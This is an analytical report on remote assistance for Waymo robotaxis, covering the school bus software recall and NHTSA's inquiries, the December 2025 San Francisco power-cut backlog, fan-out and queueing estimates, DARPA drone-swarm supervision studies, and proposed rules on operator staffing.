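Waymo cars had been passing school buses for months before the Austin incident, at least partly for a different reason. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about one such case. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car came out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near children getting off, and turned left around it.

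In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars are designed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20 changed how the system predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and set off again to clear the road. The release had broken a function that worked before, as had the update that preceded the crashes of Amazon's MK30 drones.

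The first event that Waymo traced to this fault happened on September 22. Its engineers identified the cause in October. Between November 5 and 17, the company installed a fix that stops the software from prioritizing "don't obstruct" over "stay stopped for the bus". Waymo counted 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

In the faulty release, the software abandoned a correct stop without human input. On January 12, the car had stopped, asked a remote assistant for help and received a wrong answer. The fix could have worked perfectly without preventing the January incident, because nothing in Waymo's description of it concerns how a car responds to an assistant's answer. The update also contained other changes to behavior around school buses, which the filing does not describe. If one of them made cars more likely to ask an assistant, it would have replaced some software errors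 with human ones, but there is no public evidence for this.

On December 3, nearly six weeks before the incident, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the software or an assistant could use to decide that a car may proceed. It also asked for video of any remote assistance in the incidents it was investigating.

### Most counted incidents came after the fix

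The fix did not end the violations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* says the Austin school district reported five more in November, after Waymo had begun its updates. Education Week (2026) reported that by late January the district had documented 23 in all, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. If the first Atlanta case happened in May, it came before the August release and must have had another cause.

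On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified occurred after the company finished installing the fix, and that the agency will examine both the fix and the causes of the later incidents. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

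A recall query does not establish that the fix failed, and the fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the period since then includes about eight months of school. If, for example, there were 10 incidents a month before the fix and 3 a month afterward, the fix would have cut the monthly rate by 70 percent, yet 24 of the 44 incidents would have come after it. If NHTSA stopped counting much earlier, say in January, the same finding would be far worse for Waymo.

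The public cannot tell which is closer to the truth, because the total is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out. NHTSA has also not published how many of the later incidents involved an assistant. If most did, Waymo should change its prompts, its training or the authority it gives to an assistant's answer; if few did, it should look for another fault in the software, since fixing one cause would do little about the other.

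### Waymo's reply and its wider record

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. St-Pierre (2026) reports the same claim in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. The claim is encouraging if true, but the period includes the summer vacation, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation. Austin's buses carry cameras for this purpose. According to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the reports in Atlanta depend on people noticing the cars.

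Waymo's wider safety record is good. When the company announced the recall, its chief safety officer said its cars had injury crashes involving pedestrians at one-twelfth the rate of human drivers. NHTSA has opened a separate investigation into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, but none of the reports on the school bus incidents mentions an injury. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and five of the six vehicles that did so on East Oltorf Street were not Waymo's.

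It is disputed whether Waymo's cars do better or worse than human drivers around school buses in particular. The company said in December that its fix had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, roughly estimated that its record was perhaps ten times worse. A proper comparison would need the number of stopped school buses the cars had encountered, which NHTSA asked Waymo for in December 2025.

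Koopman also argues that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost his license. This is a little unfair to Waymo, whose fleet was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to figures in NHTSA (2025), or roughly as much as 7,700 average American drivers. However, a software release can introduce the same fault across the whole fleet on the same day, which does not happen with human drivers.

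The Austin school district wanted Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children take the bus. In an NHTSA email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would, and Waymo refused. A pause would have prevented violations by either the software or a remote assistant, without anyone first having to find the cause. But many passengers would have gone by ordinary car instead, and if Waymo's figures are right, human drivers injure more pedestrians. Koopman suggests two narrower measures, putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking data to avoid the buses. For a city that relies on the service, using tracking data looks better to me than a full pause, provided that the data are accurate and the district will share them.

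### Rules on training, location and licenses

Markey's office found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with assistants overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's license but not a US one. The other companies require a US license, though Motional employs a few people who can't get one because of a disability. Markey considers overseas assistance a risk because of longer delays, foreign data laws and unfamiliar traffic rules.

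The Austin incident is weak evidence for that concern, since the assistant was in Michigan. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US license and whether a slow connection delivered outdated pictures. Neither would easily explain the error. The car was stationary, and the bus had its signals on throughout the exchange, which lasted longer than the typical delay to American staff of a fraction of a second.

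Even a US license does not guarantee that an assistant knows the local law. Drivers in Ohio need not stop for an oncoming school bus on a road with four or more lanes, but drivers in Texas must stop on a street like East Oltorf. A test on the rules of the city where the cars operate would be more useful than requiring a license from any state. Such a test would not have prevented the wrong answer on January 12 if the assistant failed to see the stop arms.

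California has gone furthest in regulating these jobs. Under its earlier rules, in the California Code of Regulations, companies had to certify that each remote operator had completed the required training. On April 28, 2026, the state adopted new licensing, permit and training requirements for remote assistants as well as remote drivers, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions took effect immediately, and others will take effect in stages. Police can also issue a notice to the company when one of its driverless cars commits a moving violation.

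The new rules require a company to present a "safety case", a structured argument that its vehicles are acceptably safe. For driverless cars, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the safety case to describe what triggers a request for help, what data the assistant sees and how those data help the assistant understand the scene. The safety case must also give average and maximum latency and explain the assistant's training. These requirements address the problem in Austin more directly than a license does, because a regulator could ask to see the school bus prompt and the picture that goes with it. It would be even more useful to require companies to explain what the car does when the assistant's answer is wrong.

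In March 2026 Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry's use of remote assistance, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would introduce a bill covering assistants' location and qualifications, latency, and reporting. Reporting may prove the most valuable. Aurora told him only that the frequency of requests "varies", and May Mobility argued that such figures were not comparable between companies and could mislead. That is a fair objection to ranking companies by request frequency, since a cautious car may request help more often, but a poor reason to withhold how often the answers are wrong. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the safety of the robotaxi and its assistant should be judged together, and regulators can't do that without knowing the error rates of both.

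## Many requests at once: the San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. Many Waymo cars sent requests for help at about the same time and got answers late. While waiting, the cars stood still at intersections, and some blocked ambulances, fire engines and public transit.

### From dark signals to stopped cars

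Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's first account of the power cut, explains that a car may still ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but their requests spiked, and the backlog delayed the answers.

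Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services. The city replied two weeks later with records from its emergency and transit services, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this sequence:

| Time (p.m.) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
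| 12:00 | Some signals are already dark, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for several hours | Waymo |
| 2:20 | Firefighters arrive at the electrical substation where the power cut began and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 | Requests far exceed the usual number, and answers slow down | Waymo |
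| 5:28 | City staff phone Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 | A dispatcher phones about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars | SFMTA |

The backlog is Waymo's own explanation, and the company has not published its request logs. The timing mostly supports this explanation, except that the car at the substation was in the way more than two and a half hours before the surge. The surge began around sunset, so nightfall may have made unlit signals harder for the cars to recognize, but Waymo does not give this as a reason.

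Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96 percent of these the car drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary from the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but both seem to give the number of stops as the number of cars.

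Waymo told KQED that its staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had moved two. The city found at least four incidents in which first responders had moved a car. It identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved a blocked transit vehicle, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The SFMTA considers these figures significant undercounts because its staff were busy with the emergency. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

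Waymo's phone line for first responders also had a backlog. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers had already had trouble with Waymo's response on June 8, 2025, months before the power cut, when they made five calls without an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after a text from the mayor.

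### The fan-out formula

The number of vehicles one operator can handle without performance falling below a set level is called the fan-out. A common estimate is:

N = NT/IT + 1

One operator has time for N = NT/IT + 1 vehicles, where NT is how long a vehicle can be left alone (neglect time) and IT is how long an intervention takes (interaction time). While one vehicle runs alone, the operator can help NT/IT others, and the 1 counts the first vehicle. If a car runs for 570 seconds between requests and each request takes 30 seconds, N is 20.

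This estimate assumes that each car requests help just as the operator finishes with the previous one, so the operator is always busy and no car waits. Real requests bunch together. If both times vary randomly around the same averages (following an exponential distribution, a standard assumption in queueing theory), each of the 20 cars will wait an average of about 93 seconds for 30 seconds of help. With only 10 cars, the average wait falls to about 21 seconds.

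The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to switch attention. If it takes 15 seconds to understand each new scene, an intervention takes 45 seconds instead of 30, and one person can handle only 13 cars. Even without this extra time, if all 20 cars request help at once and each takes 30 seconds, the last one waits nine and a half minutes.

### Seventy assistants and 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). One assistant can cover that many cars because assistants only answer requests. Waymo keeps its request rate private, so the rates below are assumptions, as is the 30 seconds per request.

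| Requests per car per hour | Requests per minute, whole fleet | Assistants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 2.8 | 140 | 70 |
| 4 | 200 | 100 |

If each car sent four requests per hour, 70 assistants could answer only 140 of the 200 requests arriving each minute, so the backlog would at first grow by 60 a minute. Because waiting cars do not send new requests, the backlog would eventually level off at about 830 cars, each waiting about six minutes.

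If each car sends an average of one request per hour, independently of the others, about 25 of the 70 assistants will be busy at a time, seldom more than 40 and practically never all 70. Requests are not independent during a power cut, which can make hundreds of cars send them at once. If all 829 cars in the affected area had sent a request at the same moment, 70 assistants with no other work would have needed about six minutes to answer them all.

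Judging by Waymo's figures, the timing of the requests probably mattered more than their total. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second confirmation, the work would have taken only 58 hours, which about five people could have done between noon and 11 p.m. If ordinary requests occupied 25 assistants, the other 45 could have handled 5,400 confirmations an hour. They would have been overwhelmed only if most of the day's requests had arrived within about an hour. Otherwise, answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds, or fewer assistants may have been on duty in December than in February. Cars may also have sent requests at signals they never crossed.

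Delays can also generate more requests. A car waiting at an intersection holds up the traffic behind it, which may include other Waymo cars that then send their own requests.

### One commander and a hundred robots

For years, the US military has tried to raise the number of drones per operator. *GURU* (2026) gives a baseline of at least one operator per military drone, citing the research agency DARPA. In trials of DARPA's CODE program, one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including when communications were offline and GPS was unavailable.

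*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the final field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET program, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed a swarm of small drones and ground robots through missions in a mock town. The robots gathered intelligence, then located and secured a target.

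A program estimated the commander's mental, auditory, physical and speech workload using data from wearable sensors and a noise meter. The researchers took visual workload from a model instead of measuring it. Every five seconds, the program combined the five parts into an overall score, with 60 as the threshold for overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 percent were in the overload range. If each represents five seconds, that is about half an hour of overload in nearly 17 hours. Adams told Oregon State University that the commanders crossed the threshold frequently but for only a few minutes at a time, and that they completed their missions.

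The trial shows that one person can direct such a swarm, but it is weak evidence about ordinary operators. Its only two commanders had helped develop the system and typically used it for several hours a week. The workload program was trained on a different task, a simulation of supervising a remotely piloted aircraft, so its overload threshold may not fit swarm command. A few minutes of overload could matter a great deal during an emergency.

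The commander could manage so many robots mainly because he rarely had to direct them one at a time. He could order a search of a building and let the software choose suitable robots nearby. His workload therefore depended more on the number of orders he gave than on the number of robots. Waymo's assistants, by contrast, had to confirm crossings car by car.

The ratio also depends on which people are counted. For example, people changed the drones' batteries during missions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles, including a "swarm health engineer" who watched the communications network and the condition of individual robots.

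A separate DARPA contest for exploring tunnels and caves allowed each team only one human supervisor. The team described in *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) planned for very little human involvement until its supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong objects or locations. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, but seemingly small improvements to the oversight tools reduced it drastically.

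### Sudden changes in the number of drones

A commander's workload may also depend on how quickly the swarm grows. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to report its color and rate their workload from 1 to 7. The number of drones changed between clips, by 2 in one study and by 4 to 16 in the other.

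Small changes in the number of drones had little effect on accuracy. But after a small decrease, participants tended to rate their workload higher than when the number had stayed the same, as if they still felt the earlier effort. After an increase of eight drones, they were less accurate than people who had already been watching the larger number. This suggests that an operator who suddenly gets many more vehicles will do worse at first than a fan-out measured under steady conditions would predict.

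The experiment tested only whether people could spot a missing drone, which software could often do for them. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that real operators would spend more time assigning tasks and handling unusual problems. They also stress that fan-out depends on the task, the controls and how the swarm behaves.

Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, tested whether a better display could raise it. Thirty people each supervised six simulated drones, which flew themselves but needed a person to check photographs for targets before time ran out. One display showed the time remaining as a plain bar. The other turned the bar and the control screen red in the last five seconds, showed the time in figures, and indicated which drone to deal with first.

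Here fan-out meant the time available for the tasks divided by the time participants needed. With the second display, it rose from 3.01 to 3.26, the average task took 8 percent less time, and participants completed 97 percent of the tasks, up from 95 percent. The gains are useful but modest, and practice may explain some of them, because everyone used the plain display first according to the paper's description of the procedure. Its results section, however, describes the order as random.

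Participants could handle six drones, even though their fan-out was about three, because the drones rarely all needed attention at once. On most days the same is true of a robotaxi fleet, but during a power cut many cars can need help at the same time.

### One answer for many cars

Waymo's most direct remedy is a new way to mark a region as blacked out. This gives cars there more context, so they send fewer requests about dark signals. One decision can replace hundreds of separate confirmations, much as one order can direct a group of robots. A sudden rise in such requests also triggers an internal alert.

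The drawback is that cars will make more crossings without a human check. The 7,000 crossings, which Waymo described as free of incidents, are encouraging, but an assistant had confirmed some of them, so they do not show how safely the cars cross alone. A regional mark can also be wrong or out of date, which would affect every car in the area, unlike an assistant's wrong answer about one school bus. When power returns to part of a neighborhood, each car still has to notice that the signal in front of it is working.

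### Priority for urgent requests

Waymo told city supervisors that it had created a kind of triage system for operational problems, according to SFCTA. Triage can greatly reduce the harm from delays, though it cannot shorten the total wait. Suppose that 829 cars request help at once and 20 of them are blocking emergency vehicles. If 70 assistants answer in random order, those 20 will wait about three minutes on average, and some will wait nearly six. If those 20 go first, they will all get an answer within about half a minute, and the other cars will wait only slightly longer.

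The difficulty is knowing which 20 to choose. On December 20, much of the information needed to make that choice reached Waymo through a phone line that had its own backlog. California law required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds by July 1, 2026. The city's fire and emergency departments also want their "avoid the area" notices to go directly into Waymo's software. At the hearing, Waymo's program manager for incident response would not commit to this.

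Answering the most urgent request first can be a mistake. Lim and colleagues describe an operator who needs three seconds for a task when one drone has two seconds left and another has four. An operator who starts with the first drone will probably miss both deadlines. An assistant could likewise spend several minutes on a car that needs a tow truck while others wait for a simple "yes".

### Reserve staff and adaptive automation

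Extra staff could shorten every wait, but in the worst case, answering 829 simultaneous requests within a minute would require about 415 assistants. Most would have almost nothing to do on a normal day, and boredom also causes problems for operators. On-call staff would cost less but need time to log in and understand the situation. Waymo says it can add assistants to match demand and has improved its staffing for major incidents, but it gave the city's supervisors no numbers.

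An early warning makes on-call staff more useful. Signals had begun to go dark about five hours before the surge, which was probably long enough to bring in more people. An alert based only on requests might have come too late, so it would be better to watch for reports of power cuts as well.

Adaptive automation gives the machine more of the work when the operator is overloaded. Adams and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on a simulated remotely piloted aircraft, in which a system that adjusted its level of autonomy to the operator's estimated workload improved overall performance. A robotaxi company could similarly let cars proceed with less certainty when the queue of requests is long. But the cars would then take more risk because the operators were busy, even though the street was no safer. It would be wiser to drop the least valuable confirmation requests and keep sending those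 about school buses, however long the queue.

### Safe behavior while waiting

Waymo's confirmation check worked like level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts only if a person approves, so a car without an answer stayed where it was. At level 6, the car would send the assistant its planned move and go ahead after, say, 20 seconds unless the assistant objected. This seems reasonable at a dark traffic signal that the car has identified with some confidence, since it can still check for cross traffic and creep forward, but it would be a bad rule for a car stopped beside a school bus.

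A car can also get out of the way while it waits, as Aurora's trucks should do on a freeway. On a crowded street there may be nowhere to pull over, especially for dozens of cars at once. It would help to send the request earlier, while the car could still turn off before the dark intersection.

In May 2026, at the request of CPUC staff, Waymo supplied more information about its procedures for rider safety during disruptions (CPUC, 2026). Single events have still stopped several of its cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens stranded in traffic after a fireworks show, some of which ran out of power. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that flooded streets stopped several more that November. Neither case is known to have involved a backlog of requests, and faster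 answers would not have fixed the dead batteries or the flooding.

### Rules on drones per person

The FAA's Part 107 rules for small drones allow a person to pilot only one drone at a time unless the agency grants a waiver, as it does for light shows. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. These would allow one person to oversee several highly automated aircraft. They would also cap the size of some fleets, for example at 100 active aircraft for a delivery company with the simpler of two kinds of approval, but these caps would not limit how many aircraft each person oversees.

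Robotaxi companies have been reluctant to discuss their ratios of vehicles to assistants. Markey asked for any internal policies on this ratio, and Aurora's reply gives no figure. At the San Francisco hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to state its ratio, although it had published the numbers of assistants and cars two weeks earlier.

A fixed ratio of operators to vehicles would be a crude safety rule for drones or cars, because a ratio that is ample on an ordinary day can be far too low in a power cut. A regulator could instead require each company to show how long, and where, its vehicles would wait if every one in a district requested help within the same minute.
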